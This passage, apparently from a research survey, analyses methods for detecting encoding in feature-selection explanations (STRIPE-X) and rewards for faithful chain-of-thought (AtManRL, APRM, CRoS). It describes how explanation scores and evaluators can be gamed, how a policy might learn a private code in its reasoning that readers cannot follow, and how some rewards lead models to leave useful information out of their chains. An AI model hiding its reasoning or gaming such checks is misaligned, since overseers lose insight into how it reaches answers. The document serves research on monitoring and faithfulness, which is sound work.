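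This result depends on using log-probability. If the evaluator is judged by accuracy instead, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same guess, and the encoding explanation scores 90%, as high as the full input. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations also matched the best possible explanation on accuracy and AUROC. EVAL-X computed from either measure can therefore fail to even weakly detect encoding. This helps explain how L2X could omit a control-flow feature for most inputs in one artificial dataset without losing accuracy under the evaluator.

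### Charging for the information in the selection

Puli and colleagues turn EVAL-X into a strong detector by subtracting a penalty. They call the result STRIPE-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}(e)=\text{EVAL-X}(e)-\alpha\,\phi(e),\qquad \phi(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v)\big].$$

$E_v$ again indicates whether the selector chose the subset $v$. The information term $\phi$ measures how much information $E_v$ adds about the label once the displayed values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily the score penalizes encoding.

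For the encoding explanation in the coin example, suppose again that $a=1$. Learning the selector's choice moves the probability of label 1 from 0.7 to 0.9 if it chose $a$ and to 0.5 if it chose $b$, and each happens half the time. With $H(p)$ for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome that has probability $p$,

$$\phi=H(0.7)-\tfrac12H(0.9)-\tfrac12H(0.5)\approx0.61-0.16-0.35=0.10 .$$

Puli and colleagues use a weight of 20, which lowers the score from −0.44 to about −2.5. The explanation that always shows $c$ has no penalty and stays at −0.69, so it now ranks higher. The table compares the scores for this example, with higher being better in every row. The ROAR figures are the retrained model's loss on the remaining coins.

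| Score | Relevant coin and $c$ (does not encode) | Always $c$ (does not encode) | Relevant coin only (encodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| KAR or original FRESH | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.33 |
| EVAL-X, accuracy | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| EVAL-X, log-probability | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.44 |
| STRIPE-X, weight 20 | −0.33 | −0.69 | −2.5 |

STRIPE-X also provides a threshold, so it can test an explanation on its own. Correct probabilities based on the displayed values do at least as well on average as probabilities that ignore those values. A non-encoding explanation therefore never scores below $-H(y)$, the negative of the label's overall uncertainty, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. If the estimates are accurate, any explanation that scores below this threshold must be encoding. A score above it does not rule out encoding, because a small amount may not lower the score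 enough to cross the threshold.

Estimating the information term takes another network besides the evaluator. Puli and colleagues rely on the symmetry of mutual information. If the selector's choice helps to predict the label, then the label also helps to predict the choice. The procedure is:

1. Train an evaluator to predict the label from random subsets of the features.
2. Train another network to predict, from the values in a subset, whether the selector chose that subset. Train it both with the label and with a blank in the label's place.
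3. For each explanation, draw likely labels from the evaluator and measure how much the other network's prediction changes when it receives them.
4. Average these changes to get $\phi$, multiply by the weight and subtract the result from EVAL-X.

### Cats, dogs and a colour that decides between them

Puli and colleagues also compared the scores on the four-patch images that they had used to test REAL-X. Two patches showed the colour that decided which of the other two, each a cat or a dog, set the label. They trained on 8,000 images, tested on 10,000 and compared five explanations:

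| Explanation | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the predicted label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

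ROAR gave two of the encoding explanations the same score as the ideal one. It gave the position-based code a low score, but not necessarily because it detected the code. Removing one colour patch leaves the other patch and both animals, so the label can still be predicted from them.

EVAL-X ranked the ideal explanation first but ranked two encoding explanations above the non-encoding one that always shows the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X ranked both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones, with the −0.69 threshold separating the two groups.

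The marginal encoding in the last row fell below the threshold by less than the theory would predict. The gap between its two scores, −0.41 and −0.87, is 20 times the information term, so that term was about 0.023. It would have been about 0.22 if the networks had recognised every animal perfectly. They clearly did not, since the ideal explanation determines the label completely and should have scored 0 on EVAL-X instead of −0.34. With a weight of 10 instead of 20, the marginal encoding would have scored about −0.64 and passed the threshold test, although it would still have ranked below both non-encoding explanations.

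### Encoding in Llama 3's explanations

The other experiment used explanations from Llama 3, which had not been trained jointly with a predictor for this task. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews from a template. The first sentence of each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. The second was either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives, so it determined which adjective applied to the film.

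In one experiment, Llama 3 was asked for a review's sentiment about a film and for the words behind its answer. The review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow". When the review ended with "that is it", Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When it ended with the instruction to swap, Llama 3 selected "resplendent". This is marginal encoding, because the final sentence changed the selection without appearing in it. In over 70% of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

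The prompt told Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at. Following that instruction would have prevented encoding, because the second sentence would have been visible. But the prompt also asked for as few words as possible. That request may partly explain the omissions, and every version of the experiment included it. The result still shows that explicitly asking for completeness is not enough to prevent encoding.

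To score the explanations, Puli and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small language model, as the evaluator and the network that predicts the selection. The EVAL-X score was −0.497, above the −0.69 that an uninformative explanation would get, so EVAL-X alone would not have revealed the encoding. The information term was 0.114, close to the 0.10 in the coin example, and the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold. These figures cover only the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 of the reviews.

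### Where STRIPE-X can fail

Both parts of STRIPE-X depend on trained networks, which make mistakes. In an example by Puli and colleagues, the label depends on two coins, and two further features are pure noise. A badly trained evaluator predicts with certainty label 1 when it receives only the first noise feature and label 0 when it receives only the second. A selector can then get a perfect EVAL-X score by showing whichever noise feature produces the right answer. The information term should still be large because a different network estimates it, but that network can also be wrong.

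Such mistakes are hard to rule out because the evaluator, like REAL-X's predictor, has to handle every subset of features. Puli and colleagues suggest better uncertainty estimates as one remedy. They also suggest calculating $P(y\mid x_v)$ with a generative model that fills in the hidden features, and keeping whichever estimator predicts best on held-out data.

Choosing the weight is also difficult. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some weight ranks the non-encoding one higher. The weight needed depends on the encoding explanation and grows as its information term shrinks, so no single weight is guaranteed to work for all of them. In the coin example, suppose a selector encodes slightly, showing the relevant coin 52% of the time and the irrelevant one 48% of the time. With a weight of 20, it scores −0.607, narrowly ahead of the −0.611 for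 always showing $a$. A larger weight would correct this ranking, but it would also magnify any error in the information term and could push a non-encoding explanation below the threshold.

The experiments also had very few possible selections: single features in the simulations, four patches in the images and five common word choices in the reviews. A selector that keeps 20 tokens out of 100 has about $5\times10^{20}$ possible masks. Most of the masks it produces would occur only once in a dataset, so a network would have almost no examples to learn when the selector chooses each one.

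Even with perfect estimates, the penalty for encoding can be very small, because $\phi$ indicates only whether the selector chose one exact subset. Suppose a selector signals a two-class label by showing one of two blank pixels. The information term is 0.69, and a weight of 20 turns it into a penalty of almost 14. Suppose instead that the selector shows a random pixel from the left half of a 784-pixel image for one class and from the right half for the other. The selection identifies the class just as reliably, but each exact pixel is now rarely chosen, and knowing that it was not chosen reveals little about the class. The information term falls to about 0.0009 and the penalty to less than 0.02, which ordinary estimation error could easily hide.

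One way around this is to compare the log-probabilities from EVAL-X and from a predictor retrained on the selector's masked inputs. The retrained predictor can learn the code but EVAL-X cannot, so the difference measures how much the code raises the log-probability. In the coin example it is about 0.12, the gap between −0.33 and −0.44. For the two-class pixel code it is 0.69, whether the selector uses two pixels or all 784. With exact probabilities, the difference is zero only when the explanation does not encode. In practice, errors in both networks affect it, and the retrained predictor has to be good enough to find the code.

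The definition of encoding also assumes that the selector reads only the input. Puli and colleagues leave the study of explainers that also see the observed label to future work. STRIPE-X is therefore not guaranteed to detect methods that leak the label by leaving out evidence against it.

Free-text explanations raise a more basic difficulty, because all of these scores treat an explanation as a subset of a fixed input. Puli and colleagues give the example of a question about who won a skiing event three years after her debut in 2021. A sentence working out that the year was 2024 would help a reader understand the answer, while highlighting words in the question would not. That sentence is not a subset of the question, so there is no mask to compare with the alternatives. Its wording can also carry information about the model's answer. Puli and colleagues leave open how to extend weak and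 strong detection to such rationales.

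## How a learned attention mask scores a chain of thought

A language model reads its own chain of thought when it produces an answer, so a mask can cover the reasoning even though it is not a subset of the question. AtManRL, which Höth and colleagues published in April 2026 and later revised, fits a new mask to each response and turns the mask into a training reward. The model that wrote the reasoning also has to recover the answer from the masked version, so there is no separate predictor.

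### Turning attention down instead of deleting text

Language models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each position, the model computes a score $a_j$ for every earlier token $j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}} .$$

Lowering a token's score makes the token count for less, although it stays in the text.

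*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) explains a model's predictions by suppressing one input token at a time, in every layer, and recording how much harder it becomes for the model to predict a given word. It ranks "burgers" as the most influential token for predicting "fries" after "Ben likes to eat burgers and".

AtMan suppresses a token by multiplying its attention scores by 0.1. If a score is negative, this increases the token's weight instead, because a score of −3 becomes −0.3. AtManRL adds a negative number, so the score always falls.

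AtMan can also miss information that appears twice, since the model can use the second copy when the first is suppressed. For images, Deiseroth and colleagues address this by suppressing similar patches together. AtManRL starts with all of the reasoning suppressed and learns what to restore, so a second copy cannot initially make up for the first.

### Scoring one rollout

Consider a school mathematics question that Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, use as an example. A dance class has 20 students, of whom 20% take contemporary dance. Of the remaining students, 25% take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. What percentage takes hip-hop? Suppose a rollout works out that 4 students take contemporary dance, 16 remain, 4 of those take jazz and 12 take hip-hop, and then answers 60%. AtManRL would process it as follows:

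1. Compare the answer with the reference answer to get the outcome reward.
2. Give every reasoning token a mask value of −0.4. Multiply the values by 10 and add them to the attention scores, so that each reasoning token's score falls by 4.
3. Hold the model's weights fixed and adjust the mask values by gradient descent for 200 steps, to make the answer probable again. No value may rise above 0, which is the point where attention is back to normal.
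4. Normalise the final mask values and average them over the reasoning tokens to get the saliency reward.
5. Add the outcome reward, repeat for the other rollouts in the group and update the model with GRPO.

Lowering a token's attention score by 4 multiplies its weight by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, before softmax rescales the total. Suppose the model attends equally to 50 question tokens and 50 reasoning tokens when it writes the answer. If the mask lowers each reasoning token's score by 4, the reasoning's share of the attention falls from half to about 1.8%. If the problem is easy enough to solve without written reasoning, the model can still answer from the question, so fitting the mask needs to restore little of the attention to the reasoning.

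The mask values are on a logarithmic scale. A token whose value has risen halfway, from −0.4 to −0.2, has regained only about 14% of its original weight before rescaling. An average of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the answer needed half of the attention to the reasoning.

Fitting the mask also takes a lot of compute. Each of the 200 steps runs the model forwards and then propagates gradients back to the mask, so a group of eight rollouts needs 1,600 steps before a single update to the model's weights. AtMan, by comparison, needs one forward pass per token and no gradients.

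### A sign that appears to be reversed

In the first version of the paper, the normalised mask is each value $m_i$ divided by −0.4, so the saliency reward for $T$ reasoning tokens is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{m_i}{-0.4}.$$

In the formula, a token that stays suppressed has a value of −0.4 and contributes 1, while a fully restored token contributes 0. But Höth and colleagues describe the important tokens as those the optimiser must restore. If it fully restores 20 of 100 tokens and leaves the rest suppressed, the formula gives a score of 0.8, but under their description the score should be 0.2. Taken literally, the formula rewards reasoning that the model doesn't need.

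This is probably a notation error that subtracting each term from 1 would correct. The printed formula would reward a policy for adding text that the answer doesn't need, whereas a policy can raise the average share of restored tokens by dropping such text. Training with the reward made the reasoning much shorter, which fits the corrected formula. This evidence is indirect, and a better but still simple test would be to add irrelevant sentences to a chain, fit the mask again and see whether the reward goes up or down.

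### Which answer the mask has to restore

The first version is also inconsistent about the target. The prose refers to tokens crucial for correct answers, but the loss uses the model's predicted answer tokens. The revised abstract refers to the tokens needed to recover "the model's answer", which agrees with the loss.

The two targets are the same when the rollout is correct. Suppose the model overlooks the word "remaining" and takes 25% of all 20 students, which gives 5 jazz dancers and a final answer of 55%. A mask fitted to 55% shows what the model relied on when it made the mistake. Fitting the mask to the reference answer, 60%, would instead show which parts of the mistaken calculation could be made to yield an answer the model never gave. This second mask would not explain the model's behaviour, and it would bring the reference answer into the explanation.

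If the target is the model's own answer, the saliency reward takes no account of whether that answer is right. A wrong chain that the model depended on can score as well as a correct one, and only the outcome reward separates them. How training combines the two rewards then becomes important. Suppose that two correct rollouts have saliency scores of 0.3 and 0.5, and two incorrect ones have the same scores. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and applying the usual GRPO formula gives:

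| Rollout | Rewards added first | Rewards normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, saliency 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Correct, saliency 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Incorrect, saliency 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Incorrect, saliency 0.3 | −1.2 | −2 |

The revised version uses "decoupled advantages", a term that normally means the calculation in the last column, which compares each reward within the group on its own scale before combining the two. This keeps a large outcome reward from making the saliency reward negligible. But with equal weights, as here, a correct rollout with low saliency ties with an incorrect one with high saliency. With a smaller weight on saliency, the correct one would rank higher again.

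### What the two versions found

In the first version, Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). AtManRL shortened the reasoning by 44% on GSM8K and 46% on MMLU compared with the baseline, while accuracy stayed about the same. They did not measure faithfulness in this version, so it offers little support for the claim in the paper's title of a step towards faithful reasoning.

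The reward explains why the chains got shorter. If a chain has 200 tokens and the mask restores 40 of them, the corrected score is 0.20. If the policy deletes 88 of the other tokens, which is 44% of the chain, the score rises to 0.36, even though the reasoning that mattered has not changed. Losing filler is fine, and the steady accuracy suggests the model did not need most of the text it stopped writing. But neither the shorter chains nor the steady accuracy shows that the remaining text is a better account of how the model reached its answer.

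Length also makes faithfulness results hard to interpret. *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with GRPO and an ordinary penalty for long reasoning. Both models became more likely to be faithful in a test that plants hints in MMLU questions, although the reward did not target faithfulness. Any reward that shortens the reasoning could therefore appear to improve faithfulness for reasons unrelated to saliency. The effect may depend on how brevity is encouraged. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares a hard cap on length, a target length given in the prompt and a length penalty relative to the other rollouts in the group.

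In the revised version of AtManRL, Höth and colleagues address this by replacing the single baseline with a series of models trained with length penalties of different strengths. The results form a curve showing how much saliency and faithfulness a length penalty alone can achieve, and the paper tests whether AtManRL lies above that curve. The experiments used three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Granite-3.3-2B and Phi-4-mini) and added the ProofWriter and QuestBench benchmarks to GSM8K and MMLU.

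AtManRL scored 3.9 to 4.0 percentage points above the curve in saliency and 5.7 to 7.7 points above in faithfulness, with about the same accuracy as baselines of similar length. Here, saliency is how often the answer changes after someone inserts a mistake into the reasoning, and faithfulness is how often the reasoning mentions a hint planted in the question.

These two tests provide much better evidence than the first version did, because neither uses an attention mask. A policy that had only learned to exploit quirks of the mask would have no obvious reason to improve on them. The hint result is more informative than the saliency result. The saliency test counts following an inserted mistake as success, but a model may do this either because it relies on its reasoning or because it has become worse at noticing errors. Mentioning a hint is harder to attribute to something else, although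 it covers only one kind of hidden influence. The gains are modest, but the comparison with length penalties makes it unlikely that they come from brevity alone.

### Which conditions for leakage the mask meets

Höth and colleagues measured accuracy, length, saliency and the mention of hints. None of these measurements tests for leakage, so the case for or against it has to rest on the method's design.

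One condition clearly holds, because fitting the mask with the answer as its target makes it class-dependent, like the explanations that hide "denies" in "denies chest pain". Suppose the dance-class reasoning first arrives at 55%, then identifies the error and reaches 60%. Fitting the mask to 60% favors restoring the second calculation and leaving the first suppressed. Anyone reading the restored tokens would think the reasoning supported 60% more firmly than it did. With the corrected sign, the suppressed tokens also lower the average, so the policy loses reward for having considered the alternative. It would get more reward by leaving out the false start, even if identifying the error was useful.

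A more serious possibility is that the mask pushes the model to the answer instead of revealing what led there. Zhang and colleagues show that changing attention alone can change a model's answer. They gave a model a long text containing three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and asked for the password. The model favoured "Yin". As they increased the attention scores of the message containing "Vin", the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed. In another test, they picked 50 mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly after misreading the text, and chose by hand which words should get more attention. The model then answered 45 correctly, with no change to the text.

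AtManRL's mask can only suppress tokens, but suppressing one gives the others more weight because attention weights add up to 1. If two reasoning tokens have equal scores and the mask restores one while leaving the other at −4, the first gets about 55 times the weight of the second. In the password test, a bias of no more than 2, or a weight ratio of about 7, was enough to change the answer. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but AtManRL's mask seems to have ample range to steer the model's answer.

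"Vin" and the words the model had misread were both in the text. Steering the model to an answer would presumably be much harder if the question and reasoning contained no material for it. But long chains often mention several candidate answers, and successfully fitting a mask to one of them is weak evidence that the reasoning supports that answer. Fitting a second mask to a wrong answer would show how weak this evidence is.

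L2X's one-pixel code depends on a predictor trained on the selector's masks, and AtManRL has no such predictor. Its language model's weights stay fixed while the mask is fitted, the mask is then discarded, and the GRPO update uses ordinary responses without a mask. The model is therefore never trained to decode masks, and no selector persists across rollouts to maintain a code. The fit could still produce an accidental artifact that works for one input, like those Dabkowski and Gal found in image masks.

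The reward also does little to encourage a code. Unlike the objectives of L2X and INVASE, it depends on the size of the mask values, not on how accurately the model recovers the answer. With the corrected sign, a code that recovered the answer from two or three tokens would leave the other tokens suppressed and earn a low score. Under the printed formula, the same code would earn a high score, and the reward would have much the same weakness as a penalty on the number of selected features.

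Fixing the weights protects the score only during those 200 steps. The next update changes the model, which then writes the next chain and reads it through the next mask. The policy receives a single number per rollout and no gradient from the mask, but over many updates that number is enough to favour whatever scores well.

Training on this score could favour some changes unrelated to better reasoning. The model might become more fragile, so that its answer fails whenever attention to any part of the chain falls. More tokens would then need restoring, and the score would rise even if the text stayed the same. Or the model might develop a private convention in which an opening phrase or a choice of format stands for a particular answer. This could grow through the kind of feedback loop that Liu and colleagues describe, except that a single network would both write and read the convention.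 The mask would correctly indicate that the answer depended on the phrase, but people reading the chain could not see why.

It is unclear how likely the policy is to learn a private code. The code would have to appear by chance in sampled responses before the reward could reinforce it, and GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages strange text. The improvement in mentioning hints is also some evidence that the policy did not learn such a code in the revised experiments. Still, the reward measures whether the answer depends on the text, and a private code would satisfy that as well as an argument would.

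Noise is a more ordinary problem. Zhang and colleagues tested how well saliency methods find the relevant part of a long prompt by hiding a single password in unrelated text. Their own method, Attention Bias Optimization, closely resembles AtManRL. It fits one attention bias per token to make a target word more probable, with a penalty on the total bias. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Attention Bias Optimization put 39% of its saliency on relevant tokens in prompts of 1,000 tokens and 15% in prompts of 10,000, compared with 19% and 3% for AtMan.

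The better method still assigned most of its saliency to text that could not have mattered. Zhang and colleagues add that its results vary between runs. A researcher studying a model can average out such errors, but GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, so errors in the fit could determine which of several equally good rollouts the update reinforces.

### When the reasoning states the answer

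Many chains of thought end by stating the result, for example "so the answer is 60%". If the model then only has to copy that number, a mask that restores only the number is accurate. It also isn't encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, because the visible number gives the answer by itself and the fact that the mask selected it adds no information. The explanation is true but unhelpful, because it shows that the model used the last line but not whether the earlier lines affected the result.

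The effect on the reward depends on what else the chain contains. The figures below are invented for a case where the fit restores only the tokens it needs and the corrected sign applies.

| Reasoning before the answer | Tokens | Restored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation that never states the percentage | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |
| The same calculation with as much filler again | 120 | 12 | 0.10 |
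| The calculation, then "so the answer is 60%" | 66 | 2 | 0.03 |
| "Hip-hop is 60%" and nothing else | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

The bare statement gets the highest score, and the full calculation with a closing statement gets the lowest, even though it might be the most useful to a reader. A policy could respond by dropping the closing statement, which would do no harm, but it could also drop the calculation, which is the reasoning the score is meant to evaluate.

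On hard problems, the outcome reward discourages the model from skipping the calculation, because doing so will more often lead to a wrong answer. It offers no such protection on problems the model can solve without writing anything down. Version 1's policy evidently did not skip the calculation entirely, because its reasoning shrank by less than half. In *CRoS*, two rewards that truncate the text shortened the reasoning much more, to averages of about 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under an outcome reward alone.

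One remedy is to find out when the model settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does this by cutting the chain after each sentence and adding a phrase that makes the model answer immediately, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". A confident answer counts as a final guess if it matches the model's answer after the full chain, and as an intermediate guess if it doesn't. The paper leaves out chains where the reasoning didn't help, including those where the model was already right without reasoning.

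A developer could use the same procedure to exclude everything after the first final guess and fit the mask only to the text before it. This would remove closing statements without penalising the calculation. It would not work in every case, because the sentence that first states the answer is sometimes also the last step of the calculation.

Another option is to follow the dependence further back. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how each step affects every later step, and not just the final answer. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one step at a time and records how the probability of each later step changes. It then fits a linear model in which the log-probability of step $t$ depends on which earlier steps are present:

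$$\log P(y_t)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau).$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$ is 1 if step $\tau$ is present and 0 if not, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of step $\tau$ on step $t$. The full formula has similar terms for the parts of the question. The number of forward passes grows only linearly with the number of steps, because a single pass gives the probabilities of all later steps.

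For the dance class, the answer would depend mostly on the closing line, but the closing line might depend on "12 students take hip-hop", which might depend on the 16 who remained. If the closing line depended on nothing before it, the calculation would probably not have contributed to the answer. Wei and colleagues point out that methods measuring only the effect on the final answer do not account for the impacts of intermediate steps.

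On GSM8K, AttriCoT's attributions predicted the models' behaviour up to 15–30% better than those of a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which blocks all attention to one sentence from the tokens after it and measures how the later text changes. The comparison used the area under a curve of the effect of removing steps. Both methods apply a fixed change and record the result. This is an advantage over AtManRL's mask, which is fitted to produce a particular answer and so can steer the model towards it.

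### Changes that would raise the risk

Tuning the language model on masked reasoning looks attractive from an engineering point of view, but it would bring AtManRL closer to the systems where leakage is well documented. A model that was never trained with suppressed attention may behave erratically when most of its reasoning is suppressed, and training it on such inputs would make its answers steadier. If the training masks were random, this would resemble the way Jethani and colleagues train an evaluator. But if the fitted masks were used, the model could learn which pattern of suppression goes with which answer, and AtManRL would lose the protection it gets from never training the model on masks.

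The other change is to replace the 200-step fit with a network that outputs the mask in one pass. Zhang and colleagues propose this to make their method faster and more consistent. The network would persist across rollouts, so it could learn a convention, and the policy, which reads the masked text and changes throughout training, could adapt to it. Whether the two developed a shared code would depend largely on what the network's objective rewarded.

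AtManRL has no mask network of this kind, but *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a related network to score a model's internal activity. This network, the Attention Process Reward Model (APRM), has about 46 million parameters. Its inputs are the language model's final-layer activations for a whole response and a map of which tokens attended to which, averaged over several layers. It groups the tokens into a smaller number of learned "concepts", analyses the connections between them and outputs one score, which then adjusts the GRPO advantage.

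APRM learns mainly from pairs of responses to the same question, and must score the correct response above the incorrect one. The label could leak through the activations, which may reflect the model's final answer and its confidence in it. The network could then learn to recognise answers that are probably right and ignore how the model reached them.

To make the network use the attention map, Han and colleagues add a second objective, which requires a response to score higher with its real attention map than with a damaged one. They then tested APRM by shuffling the attention information and leaving the activations unchanged:

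| APRM for Qwen3-1.7B | Ranks the correct response higher | After shuffling attention |
|---|---|---|
| With the second objective | 78.6% | 62.5% |
| Without it | 76.4% | 76.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude from the top row that APRM relies on attention structure and not only on the activations. The bottom row suggests that this reliance adds little to ranking performance, since the network trained without the extra objective ranked responses almost as well and hardly used attention. The extra objective trains the network to lower its score when attention is scrambled, so a large drop after shuffling is expected. A fairer estimate of what attention contributed is the difference between the two rows before shuffling, about two points.

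In a test more favourable to APRM, Han and colleagues had another language model, GLM-5.1, rate the quality of the reasoning in 1,200 responses from each of two models. Among correct responses, APRM's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.40 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger, and had almost no correlation with length. The network has therefore learned something beyond whether the answer is right. However, once they controlled for the question, correctness and length, APRM's scores explained only about two percentage points more of the variation in the ratings. GLM-5.1 also rated only the written text, so agreement with it cannot confirm that APRM recognises good internal reasoning, as it is meant to.

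Adding APRM to GRPO on the smaller model raised the average share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts from 52.6% to 56.0%, and the average accuracy of single attempts from 33.4% to 34.8%. A reward that leaks the answer could still produce these gains, because a network that detects probable correctness gives useful feedback about correctness.

The policy's attention patterns shift during training, so Han and colleagues periodically retrain APRM on the policy's latest responses. Each round uses freshly checked answers, which should correct APRM if it has been scoring wrong answers highly. Retraining does not correct APRM for rewarding a behavior that accompanies right answers without contributing to them. APRM would learn to reward that behavior, the policy would show it more often, and the association would be stronger in the next round's training data.

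## What reinforcement learning does to explanation scores

When a policy trains against APRM or any other explanation score, the score can rise because the reasoning improves, because the policy starts to encode the answer, or because it exploits another weakness in the measurement. The reward curve looks the same in all three cases. Few experiments distinguish between them, and one of the most instructive did not use reinforcement learning.

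### Raising benchmark scores by hand

Hsia and colleagues tried to raise two groups of explanation scores as far as possible without improving any explanation. The first group comes from ERASER, a benchmark for text classifiers. If $f$ is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label, $x$ the full text and $e$ the highlighted words, the scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus e),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(e)-f(x).$$

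Comprehensiveness is high if confidence falls sharply without the highlighted words, and sufficiency is high if those words alone keep confidence high. The sum of the two scores cannot exceed 1.

The wrapper that raised a comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 contains a second classifier that learns to distinguish intact reviews, highlighted words alone, and reviews with those words removed. The wrapper uses the original model's answer on intact reviews, sets the confidence to 1 on highlighted words alone, and sets it to 0 on the leftover text. For film reviews, this reduced the average confidence on leftover text from 77.7% to 1.6%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the combined score for LIME's explanations rose from 0.16 to the maximum of 1. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.77 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.37 on film reviews without it.

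This exploit works through the model's behaviour on masked text, not through the choice of highlighted words, so it isn't encoding. A policy in training could develop the same fault, because the updates that change its reasoning also change its behaviour on masked text.

The attack on EVAL-X does involve encoding. Hsia and colleagues built explanations that used nothing about the classifier except its predicted label. They calculated how much more often each word occurs in positive reviews than in negative ones, then highlighted the ten words in each new review that most favoured the predicted label. EVAL-X got 83.7% of the labels right from those words, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews, and longer highlights closed the gap. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of 10% as the sign of encoding, so these explanations passed.

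The method is a case of prediction-based encoding, since a mixed review contains both positive and negative words, and the selected words reveal which label the classifier predicted. The encoding is mild because many of the highlighted words are real evidence of sentiment. Hsia and colleagues object that such highlights reveal nothing about how the classifier reached its decision, but EVAL-X does not measure that.

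Their other method uses the evaluator's existing errors as a code for the predicted label. Anyone who has the evaluator's weights can search a review for a single word that makes it output that label, and highlight only that word. For cases where the weights are unavailable, Hsia and colleagues trained four similar evaluators and used their votes to choose which words to highlight. These explanations passed the accuracy check once they contained at least 50 words. Training the evaluator on random masks doesn't prevent this, because the code relies on errors the evaluator already makes.

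A policy wouldn't need the scorer's weights either, because thousands of scored rollouts could expose the scorer's quirks much as the four substitute evaluators did. Hsia and colleagues' result is limited by their use of accuracy and AUROC to judge EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues later showed that log-probability penalises some encoding that those two measures miss.

### Cutting, corrupting and shuffling the reasoning

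*CRoS* compares several explanation scores as rewards in actual reinforcement learning. It trains Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on 12,000 puzzles about social relationships and number grids. Every trained model receives a reward for correct answers and a small one for the right format. Five of them also receive one of these rewards, and only when the answer is correct:

- **Early Answering** cuts the chain after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its steps and makes the model answer. The reward is the share of cuts that change the answer.
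- **Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR)** cuts the chain at ten points and measures how far the probability of the original answer moves.
- **Adding Mistakes** inserts a wrong conclusion at one of five points and lets the policy continue from there. The reward is the share of insertions that change the answer.
- **Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR)** gives the chain, without its final answer, to a frozen copy of the original model, once with the question and once without it. The reward is 1 if the two answers agree.
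- **CRoS** shuffles the lines of the chain and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

In the dance-class example, a shuffle might put "12 take hip-hop" before "16 students remain". If $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after chain $s$, and $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_M$ are shuffled versions, the CRoS score is

$$F=\ell(s)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s_j).$$

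A frozen copy of the model from before training supplies the probabilities, and the experiments use two shuffles per chain. CRoS then ranks the correct rollouts for each question by $F$ and gives them evenly spaced rewards from −0.3 to 0.3.

The table shows accuracy on five kinds of logic puzzle and game that were not in the training data. Hint acknowledgement is the share of cases in which the reasoning chain mentioned the hint's influence, counting only cases where a planted wrong hint overturned a correct answer.

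| Training | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Hint acknowledgement | Mean length in tokens | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% | 1,331 | 0.106 |
| Outcome reward only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 1,890 | 0.139 |
| With Early Answering | 34.2% | 4.8% | 350 | 0.154 |
| With CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 316 | 0.191 |
| With Adding Mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% | 754 | 0.159 |
| With SR | 43.8% | 13.3% | not reported | 0.106 |
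| With CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 1,762 | 0.218 |

The two truncation rewards did the most damage, and *CRoS* gives a plausible reason. If a chain contains little useful information, the answer is close to a guess, and a guess is likely to change wherever the chain is cut. The policy can therefore raise its reward by leaving useful information out of the chain. Another language model classified 41% of the steps as informative after training with Early Answering and 31% after CIR, compared with 52% under the outcome reward alone. Only 27% of the chains for Early Answering and 30% for CIR explicitly derived their answer, compared with 74% for CRoS.

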